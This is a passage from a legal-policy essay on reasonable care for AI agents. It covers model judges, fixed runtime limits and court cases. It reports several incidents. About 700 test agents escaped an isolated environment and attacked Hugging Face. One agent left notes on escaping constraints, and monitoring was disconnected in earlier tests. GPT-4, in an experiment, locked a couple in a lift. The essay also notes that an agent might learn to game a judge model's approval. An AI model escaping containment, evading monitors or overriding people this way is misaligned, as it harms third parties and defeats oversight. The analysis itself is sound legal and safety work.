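A broad duty not to defeat a rule's purpose works only if someone applies it sensibly. If a language model could do that, companies might not need many precise rules. They could keep the legal standard in its ordinary words and use the model to check, before each action, whether a reasonable person would take it. This could be the agent itself or a separate model that reviews the agent's proposed actions.

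### Agents that reason about the law

In *Law-Following AI*, the best-known proposal of this kind, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes work, especially for governments, should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. The alternative is what they call an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so helps its principal and it expects to get away with it.

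O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into code, as earlier scholars mostly imagined, because language models can read statutes and cases in plain English, look up changes and consult a lawyer about hard questions. They don't expect an agent to obey every law perfectly, but they count basic tort law among the laws that matter most. Negligence is a large part of tort law, so an agent that follows tort law has to judge what is reasonable. They also warn that it may sometimes be harder to tell whether an agent was negligent than whether it intended something. An instruction to defraud a customer is good evidence of intent, but an agent's instructions don't show whether its backup was recent enough.

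When the law is unclear, an agent could act on its prediction of what a court would decide, as long as it doesn't count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. In negligence, this prediction is usually a probability, because two juries can disagree about the same conduct. Even with an open standard, then, somebody has to choose and defend a limit on the legal risk an agent may take. If an agent puts the chance that a jury would find a deletion careless at 20%, it must stop under a 10% limit but may go ahead under a 30% limit. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents run some legal risk, but leave the amount for later research.

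### Simulated reasonable people

A model that judges reasonableness should at least be able to predict what ordinary people find reasonable. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested this by repeating three published experiments with language models in place of the human participants, collecting nearly 10,000 answers.

Asking a model directly what the law requires would mostly test its memory of textbooks. If a model sees two versions of a story side by side, it may also guess which difference the experimenter cares about. Arbel therefore presented each story in a new session, with no memory of the others, and compared the average answers to different versions. In half of the sessions in the negligence and consent studies, he told the model to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner with a high school education. In the other half, the model answered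 in its usual voice.

Arbel's negligence study repeated an earlier experiment by Jaeger, giving seven language models the same four stories about accidents that Jaeger had given to 99 people. In each story, someone had left out a precaution. Either 90% or 10% of people normally took that precaution, and it was either worth its cost or too expensive. Participants decided whether the person was negligent and how sure they were, and the two answers together gave a score on a 21-point scale.

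| | Rise in score when the precaution was common | Rise in score when it was worth its cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Models playing a described person | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Models in their usual voice | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 to 1 |

How common the precaution was affected people's judgments far more than its cost did, and the effect of cost was too small to distinguish from chance. Commonness also mattered more than cost for the models playing described people, except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both factors affected the models more than they affected people, and the effect of cost was about four times as large. Mistral Medium came closest to the human results, with effects of 7.42 for commonness and 1.69 for cost.

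Arbel suggests that either the models learned from legal writing that cost should matter, or people may also care about cost and Jaeger's experiment was too small to show it. Jaeger's later, much larger experiments support the second explanation, because cost did affect people's judgments in them.

In the consent study, a customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give it away. The shop clerk lies either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but also that he had consented more when told that lie. Seven of eight models showed each half of this odd pattern. However, their consent ratings were much lower, averaging between 2.1 and 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with between 3.7 and 4.7 for people.

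The last study concerned a $2.99 fee hidden in the fine print after a flyer had promised no fees. Like the public, all eight models rated the fee highest on whether it would hold up in court, lower on whether the customer had agreed to it, and lowest on fairness. Five models' exact ratings were closer to those of ordinary people and three models' were closer to those of legally trained respondents, a split that could easily be due to chance.

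These results show that models can reproduce some patterns in human judgment that textbooks would not predict. They are weaker evidence than 10,000 human answers would be, because they come from only eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, and Arbel cannot rule out that the models learned clues in training. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that other replications have found both matches and mismatches, sometimes depending on the model.

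### Why agreeing with people may not be enough

The negligence result fits poorly with the law because the Hand formula ignores how common a precaution is. A judge who thought like Jaeger's participants might well have excused the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper*.

AI agents are new, so many sensible precautions will be rare at first. Suppose only 10% of companies make their agents confirm that a separate backup exists before deleting anything. A model that weighed custom as heavily as people do would be lenient towards the other 90%, even if the check took almost no time or money. If thousands of companies relied on the same model, its leniency would help keep the precaution rare, and that rarity would lead to more leniency. This would matter less in medicine, where custom mostly sets the standard of care anyway.

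A company that only wants to predict jurors' decisions might want its model to share their bias, but a regulator that wants agents to prevent accidents would not.

Arbel proposes that courts and regulators consult models like a dictionary, to check their own assumptions about what ordinary people think, and disclose the model and instructions they used. The models would not decide cases. Arbel also concludes that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at measuring how much they matter. A model judge that can block an agent's actions has to do both, because many decisions depend on whether the burden of a precaution outweighs the risk.

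### Twelve readings of one rule

Models can also disagree about what a written principle means. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. A couple who seemed unaware of a deadly epidemic and a lockdown asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked the couple in for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them longer might do more harm than good. A reasonable lift operator would have warned them and let them decide.

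To measure such disagreements, He and colleagues adapted 56 principles that Anthropic had published to guide its model Claude. Twelve "interpreters" then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each principle. The interpreters were all the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, given twelve different instructions based on how lawyers read statutes, such as to read the principle narrowly or to read it broadly.

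If a share p of the interpreters think that a response complies, their disagreement is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when all twelve agree, about 0.41 when they split eleven to one, and 1 when they split six to six. For the five principles that caused the most disagreement, the average over 5,000 conversations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41.

He and colleagues then had another model rewrite these five principles to reduce the disagreement, which fell to between 0.02 and 0.10. For instance, the model changed a principle that a response "must discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty to say that it "must not promote or condone" them, and average disagreement fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning.

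But the new principle about torture requires less than the old one. A soup recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture, so the old wording left room for disagreement about almost every conversation. Some of the improvement probably came from replacing a duty to do good with a duty not to do harm. Rewriting "take reasonable care" could similarly reduce disagreement by dropping the duty to take precautions. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not be the ones the drafter intended.

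They also gave the original principles to five models without telling them how to interpret the wording. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed more than 85% of the time on two principles, including one about desiring only humanity's benefit. Telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation usually reduced disagreement, but the size of the reduction depended on the principle and the method.

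These principles are vaguer than most safety rules, and He and colleagues did not test "reasonable care" itself. But that phrase is also vague, so a company that asked one model for a verdict might have got a different verdict from another model.

### Ordinary care or something better

Even if a judge were perfectly consistent, someone would have to decide whose conduct it should use as a benchmark. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) argues that researchers should explicitly train and test AI systems to behave as a reasonable person would. The reasonable person differs from the average person, who may occasionally text while driving.

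In Rane's account of negligence, a court asks whether a reasonable person in the same situation would have taken a precaution that would have prevented a foreseeable harm. Rane's example is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it. The court compared him with a man of ordinary prudence, so it did not matter whether he thought the risk was worth taking.

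An AI agent may be able to foresee much more than a person could. It might read a year of server logs in a few seconds and notice that a database it is about to delete still handles payments every Friday. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a test that would allow for this, though they propose it for crimes such as deceiving customers. The test is what a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected to happen.

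The same test would be lenient where an agent has less information than a person would. An AI that renews a patient's blood pressure tablets can't see that she has lost weight. It could still pass the test, and a court would then have to ask whether the company was careless to rely on an AI that never sees its patients.

Participants at the 2025 workshop discussed whether comparing AI with people sets the bar too low, since AI can outperform people at many tasks. One proposal would treat an AI's conduct as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for everyone doing the same kind of work, human or AI. Suppose three groups each carry out a million similar tasks:

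| Who does the work | Injuries per million tasks | Verdict under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | Not applicable |
| Agent A | 20 | Reasonable |
| Agent B | 70 | Unreasonable |
| Average of all three | 63 | |

Agent B fails even though it causes 30% fewer injuries than people do. Without Agent A, the average would be 85 and Agent B would pass. The standard therefore rises as better systems arrive, much as a cheap new radio could change what a careful tug owner had to carry.

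An injury rate is far easier to check than whether an act was reasonable, if someone records the injuries and defines "the same kind of work". But negligence concerns particular acts, and an agent with an excellent record can still do something careless. Rane adds that the type of mistake matters as well as the number, including whether people could understand it and limit the damage. An agent might make half as many errors as a human bookkeeper, but in places where no colleague would think to look.

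Under another proposal discussed at the workshop, a court would examine both the AI and its developer. The more reasonably the AI behaved, the less care the law would require of the developer. This would reward developers for building careful systems, but the court would still have to decide how reasonably the AI had behaved.

### Can anyone check the judge?

A program can easily confirm that a model approved an action, but not that the model was right to approve it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, distinguish formal guarantees that an AI system complies with the law from probabilistic specifications, which are a different level of assurance. A model's judgment of what is reasonable can only have a measured success rate, unlike a spending limit, which can be formally guaranteed.

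Suppose a company collects 500 records of agents at work, and experienced engineers agree about which actions were careless. If a language model's judgments match theirs in 475 cases, its true rate of agreement on similar cases is probably between 93% and 97%. At 95%, the model would misjudge about 500 of every 10,000 actions. The estimate also leaves out cases where the engineers disagree, which are the most likely to end up in court. GLEAN, the medical system that calibrates a model's ratings against past diagnoses, has an easier task because doctors often find out later what was wrong with the patient.

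The result may not hold either if the prompt or model changes. For the same accidents, Arbel's models gave cost about a third less weight when they role-played people described to them than when they answered in their usual voice. Switching models could also change which factor mattered more. A company that updated the model it used as a judge might therefore change its standard of care without noticing.

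The company could keep the old version of the judge model and its exact instructions, and rerun all 500 cases before changing either. But the old model would become less suitable as common practice and the available precautions changed. An agent trained to get its actions approved might also learn which descriptions lead the judge to approve them, so the company should give the judge the logs as well as the agent's account.

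Unequal treatment is easier to test for. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent might learn that men commit more violent crime, and then refuse a request from a man that it would grant to a woman. A tester can submit the same request twice, changing only the person's sex, and compare the answers, which would be almost impossible to do with a human jury.

### Fixed limits with a judge behind them

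Companies don't have to choose between rules and a model's judgment for everything an agent does. They can put fixed limits on the gravest acts and use a model for the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues' view that some laws matter much more than others points in the same direction. For an agent that manages databases, the arrangement might work like this:

1. A runtime monitor blocks any permanent deletion without a separate backup and the owner's approval.
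2. A model reviews every action that passes, and asks whether a careful engineer would do it now and in this way.
3. If the model objects or is unsure, the agent waits for a person.
4. The model can never approve something that the monitor has blocked.

In the Saturday deletion, the agent had a backup and the owner's approval, so the monitor would let it proceed. The model might detect that the rental counters were about to open and that the replacement database was not ready, even if nobody had written a rule about Saturdays.

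The arrangement doesn't help when a fixed limit is too strict. In the example of the leaking driving licences, a monitor enforcing the rule on credentials would still stop the agent from using the only available key. Letting the model grant exceptions would solve this, but then anyone who could mislead the model could get past the limit. Fixed limits are therefore best for acts where a wrong approval would be much worse than a wrong refusal, such as permanent deletions that can safely wait.

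VerClin, the medical system, offers some indirect evidence for combining fixed limits with a model's judgment, since its logic and a language model together scored higher than either did alone. But that test measured the quality of medical answers, and VerClin did not block anything. In a direct test, agents would attempt the same few hundred tasks under fixed limits, under a model's judgment and under both. Experienced engineers would then judge which actions were careless and which refusals were unnecessary.

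## AI agents in court: what a written rule is worth and who revises it

A company's agents will sometimes cause harm however it combines fixed limits with a model's judgment, and a court may then have to decide how much weight to give those limits. The largest case so far concerns experimental models whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing in July 2026. About 700 agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

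### California's suit against OpenAI

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

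The claims do not include negligence. Hugging Face, which suffered the damage, is the obvious party to bring a negligence claim, rather than the state. Florida, by contrast, included claims for negligence and gross negligence in its suit over ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

Even so, much of Bonta's argument would fit a negligence case. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI left out precautions against a danger it knew about. Some of those precautions would be fairly easy to write as checkable constraints, but each leaves something to judgment:

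| What Bonta alleges | A constraint that would address it | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The testing environment was flawed and exploitable | Stop the test if an agent connects to any outside address | How hard to search for escape routes nobody has found yet |
| OpenAI removed the safeguards it builds into its public models | Do not run a model without its safeguards unless a named person approves | When a test needs a model that will not refuse to hack |
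| OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before | Have a person review every alert within an hour | Which events should raise an alert |
| OpenAI continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak | Do not restart a test after an escape until someone has signed off the repair | How much evidence of weakness is enough to stop |

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave destructively to complete a task. Fifteen state attorneys general had argued in August, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), that the company was on notice. They cited reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

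Foreseeability depends on how specifically one describes the danger. Probably nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that these agents would attack Hugging Face by this route, but anyone who tests hundreds of agents on hacking can predict that some may try to hack something outside the test. Courts usually require only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, which favours the state. The reported warnings, if accurate, strengthen its argument.

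OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point has some support. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole industry can be careless, so other laboratories' failings would not clear OpenAI.

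The case is at its first stage, and no court has tested the allegations. But OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although Bonta says it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If a court counted each of the 80 as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total would be far larger if the court instead counted every customer who relied on a misleading promise.

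The orders Bonta wants may matter more than the penalties. The LabMD order failed because it was too vague to enforce, so any order California wins will have to specify what OpenAI must do. Those terms could look much like the second column of the table, and breaking them could put the company in contempt of court.

### Rules a company writes for itself

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Claimants have made this argument for more than a century, usually about staff manuals, and American courts disagree about how much it should count.

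- **Virginia** has traditionally kept such rules from the jury. In *Virginia Railway & Power Co. v. Godsey* (1915), its highest court held that a company cannot fix its legal duty to others by adopting private rules.
- **Indiana** lets the jury see the rules but does not treat them as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle in a store's garden area. The trial judge told jurors that the store's manual tended to show what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial, because the test is what a reasonable person would do, whatever the company believes.
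- **New York** excludes some rules. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), its highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

Suppose a company requires hourly backups of any database that its agents can delete. An agent deletes one when the newest backup is five hours old. A Virginia jury might never hear about the hourly rule, while an Indiana jury could consider it along with the other evidence. In New York, the court would first have to decide whether hourly backups go beyond reasonable care, which is the question the rule was meant to settle.

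The courts have good reason to be cautious, because if every breach of a strict internal rule counted as negligence, companies would be legally safest writing lax rules or none. The Indiana court wanted companies to be able to set themselves higher standards than the law requires without making those standards legal duties.

However, this protection does not cover promises to the public. In a deception claim, a court compares what the company said with what it did, so the company's own rule effectively becomes the standard. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers by assuring them that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. If OpenAI had promised hourly backups and made them every five hours, showing that five hours was reasonable would be no defence.

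An employee can ignore a staff manual, but an agent can't easily break a rule that a working monitoring program applies to every action. Lawsuits are therefore more likely to concern a rule that was missing, too loose or switched off. A switched-off rule may damage the company's case most, because it shows that the company had thought of the danger and had a practical way to reduce it. Both facts matter even if the court refuses to treat the rule as the standard of care.

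A company that follows its own constraints still has to justify them, as Merrill Lynch had to justify its order limits. Test results, records of rejected alternatives and an outside review would be better evidence of care than a log of passed checks.

### Blaming the machine

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its website chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

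Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

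The case is a rare decision on whether a company took reasonable care over what its AI told a customer. However, the chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an AI agent, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada lost partly because it gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A record of how the airline had tested the chatbot's answers might have helped.

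California has since barred the argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not defend themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

Claimants must still prove their case under AB 316. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in a separate suit over the attack, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers people who access a system "knowingly and without permission". AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted alone, but the nonprofit has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely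 without merit" and says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit argues that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control.

AB 316 probably makes written constraints more important in negligence cases. A company that can't blame the agent has to defend its own precautions, so it will want to show which actions it had blocked, what it had tested and why it did not remove the remaining risk.

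### Four ways to give rules more legal force

In all these cases, a court decides the weight of a written rule afterwards. Several scholars and legislators have proposed settling it beforehand.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent would meet the standard of reasonable care if its design enforced four things:

1. **Constraint verification gates.** Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it plans to do and gets a person's confirmation. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences.
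2. **Epistemic transparency.** When someone may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. **Runtime grounding.** During long tasks, the system periodically checks that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for, for example by making it renew its permissions.
4. **Forensic logging.** The company keeps records of instructions, actions and approvals in a form that reveals tampering.

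Yao's main example is a man who asked an AI agent to find him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Yao proposes that a court use the log to determine whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the permissions granted, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

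The sponsorship was a means to the man's goal, but he had never approved a payment of that size. If the agent had no spending cap or confirmation step, Yao would generally hold its developer or the company running it responsible. The man might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts.

Yao argues that courts could apply this standard without expertise in machine learning, because they would only have to check whether the features exist. Courts could check for a confirmation step this way, but they would learn little from its presence about whether it works. Yao accepts that users may get used to confirming everything, and that nobody has tested the standard against real verdicts. The standard also requires "proportionate" grounding, and deciding what is proportionate is still a judgment about reasonable care. The Saturday deletion at PocketOS would have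 passed the first gate, because the agent described the deletion and Crane approved it.

The fourth requirement is perhaps the most useful, because the company that might be liable usually controls the records and so has an incentive to keep few of them. Under Yao's proposal, a court could treat missing logs as evidence of a defective design, or make the company prove that it was not at fault.

In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), Omri Rachum-Twaig proposed "quasi-safe harbours" for AI-based robots, rules that might include duties to monitor the robot, build in an emergency stop, and provide support and software repairs. A company that broke these rules would be presumed negligent. A company that followed them could still be found negligent, but the claimant would have to prove it in the usual way. This is nearly the reverse of Ohio's safe harbour for data security, which rewards companies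 for following a framework.

Colorado's legislature took the more generous approach in its 2024 law on AI. The law required developers and users of certain systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Anyone who carried out the listed steps, which for users included a risk management programme and regular impact assessments, gained a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so the presumption did not apply to private negligence claims. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one that mainly required notice and disclosure, so no court interpreted the presumption.

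California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-licensed private bodies certify AI developers. In an early version of the bill, certification would have protected developers in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee that May.

| Scheme | Company follows the rules | Company breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Yao's Reasonable Agent | It meets the standard of care | It falls short, and missing logs may shift the burden of proof |
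| Rachum-Twaig's quasi-safe harbours | Ordinary negligence law applies | The court presumes negligence |
| Colorado's 2024 law | The court presumes reasonable care | The company loses the presumption |
| California's SB 813, early form | It gains protection in injury suits | Ordinary negligence law applies |

Rachum-Twaig's scheme carries the least risk if the rules are bad. A company that followed an outdated list would still have to face a jury, whereas under the Californian bill it might escape liability because a certifier had not updated its rules. But his scheme also gives companies the least reason to support it, since it could only hurt them.

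### From a judgment to a new constraint

A court that finds a company careless normally awards damages and does not rewrite the company's software. Someone at the company has to work out what should change. *Moffatt* is simple enough to show the steps:

1. **Read the holding.** The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care over accuracy. It did not make the airline liable for every mistake a chatbot might make.
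2. **Find the condition that failed.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page, and nothing compared the two.
3. **Decide how far the lesson extends.** It could cover bereavement fares, all refunds, or everything the chatbot tells customers.
4. **Rewrite the rule.** For example: when a customer asks about a refund, quote the current policy page, unless no page covers the question, then pass it to a member of staff.
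5. **Retest.** The engineers replay Moffatt's question and several thousand old conversations, to see which wrong answers the rule prevents and which good ones it now blocks.
6. **Redeploy.** The company records the date and keeps the old version, because a later claim about an earlier conversation will depend on what the rule was then.

The third step is the hardest, because the tribunal's reasoning was broader than the facts. A company that changed only its chatbot's answer on bereavement fares could make the same mistake about lost luggage. One that sent every question about money to its staff would be safe, but its chatbot would be of little use. Judges face the same choice between a narrow rule and a broad one, as Holmes did in *Goodman*.

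Companies might hesitate to tighten a rule after an accident because the change could look like an admission of fault. American courts generally do not let claimants use later safety improvements to prove negligence, but this protects the company only in claims over the accident that prompted the change. If the company breaks the new rule and another accident follows, a jury in many states could hear about the breach.

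### Why courts revise rules so slowly

Many disputes end without a holding. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. The court let her negligence claim proceed, as the advocacy group Fathom notes, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what reasonable care would have required of the company. Settlements with regulators are more informative because they often contain detailed terms, as Wawa's did, but those terms bind only the company that signed them.

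If a case does reach a jury, engineers may learn very little from the verdict. Jurors who find a company negligent for deleting a database need not say whether it should have kept a separate backup, required a second approval or scheduled the work for a quieter night. Judges can ask jurors to answer specific questions, and the answers would help engineers a good deal.

Appeal courts give reasons, but they can take years to correct a bad rule. The delay mattered less for railway crossings, which hardly changed between *Goodman* and *Pokora*. Fathom argues that AI will have changed so much by the time a case is decided that companies are unlikely to learn from the result what they should do now. It wants experts to keep the standards up to date instead. Fathom campaigns for independent bodies that would verify AI systems, so this argument supports its own proposal, but the delay is real. A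 verdict about a model from 2026 may still be useful if it concerns something that changes slowly, such as whether to keep a separate backup.

Regulators with the power to suspend a licence can act much faster. After a series of traffic violations, California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo in November 2026 to take its driverless cars off the state's freeways immediately (Lansing 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). Waymo then withdrew its cars from freeways in its other markets. A company that runs a coding agent usually needs no such licence, so a state that objects to the agent's conduct may have to sue.

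State law also varies. A constraint that helps a company in court in one state may be irrelevant in another, and an agent can act in all of them within a minute. The company could apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, which is simple but extends that state's mistakes to the others. Or it could give the agent different rules for each state, but then it would need a reliable way to tell which state's law governs an email sent from one state to another.

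### Rules that nobody can contest

A more basic objection is that a norm people can't challenge in court is not law, however accurately it copies a statute. Hildebrandt raises a similar concern about law written as code. People can dispute an official's reading of a statute, but when a monitor blocks a refund, the customer may never learn that a rule existed and has nobody to argue with.

One reply is that a company's constraints are precautions, like a railing, rather than law, and anyone they fail to protect can still sue. This reply holds up well when a rule is too loose. If a monitor lets an agent delete a customer's records, the customer has suffered harm and a court can decide that the rule was inadequate.

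But it works badly for a rule that is too strict. A patient whom an AI wrongly refuses to help, or a shopkeeper whose payments it keeps blocking, has usually lost only time or convenience, and negligence law seldom compensates for that. So most cases that reach court will concern actions that a monitor allowed. Companies will respond by tightening their rules, and few judgments will give them reason to loosen them. Pokora could challenge an overly strict rule only because it had defeated his injury claim.

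Another reply is that written constraints are easier to contest than a jury's unexplained verdict or a language model's opinion. Anyone who can read the rule can point to the word that is wrong and use an example to show why it gives a bad result. This advantage depends on the company publishing the rule, telling people when it has applied the rule to them, and letting a person override it. The law sometimes requires part of this. Yao notes that the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain important decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role.

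The objection is strongest against a full safe harbour. If following a rule protects a company completely, an injured person can't argue in court that the rule was inadequate, and a private certifier's judgment may replace the jury's. A rebuttable presumption is easier to defend because the injured person can still make that argument, though they have to show that reasonable care required more than the rule did. If the court agrees, the drafters have a reason to revise the rule.
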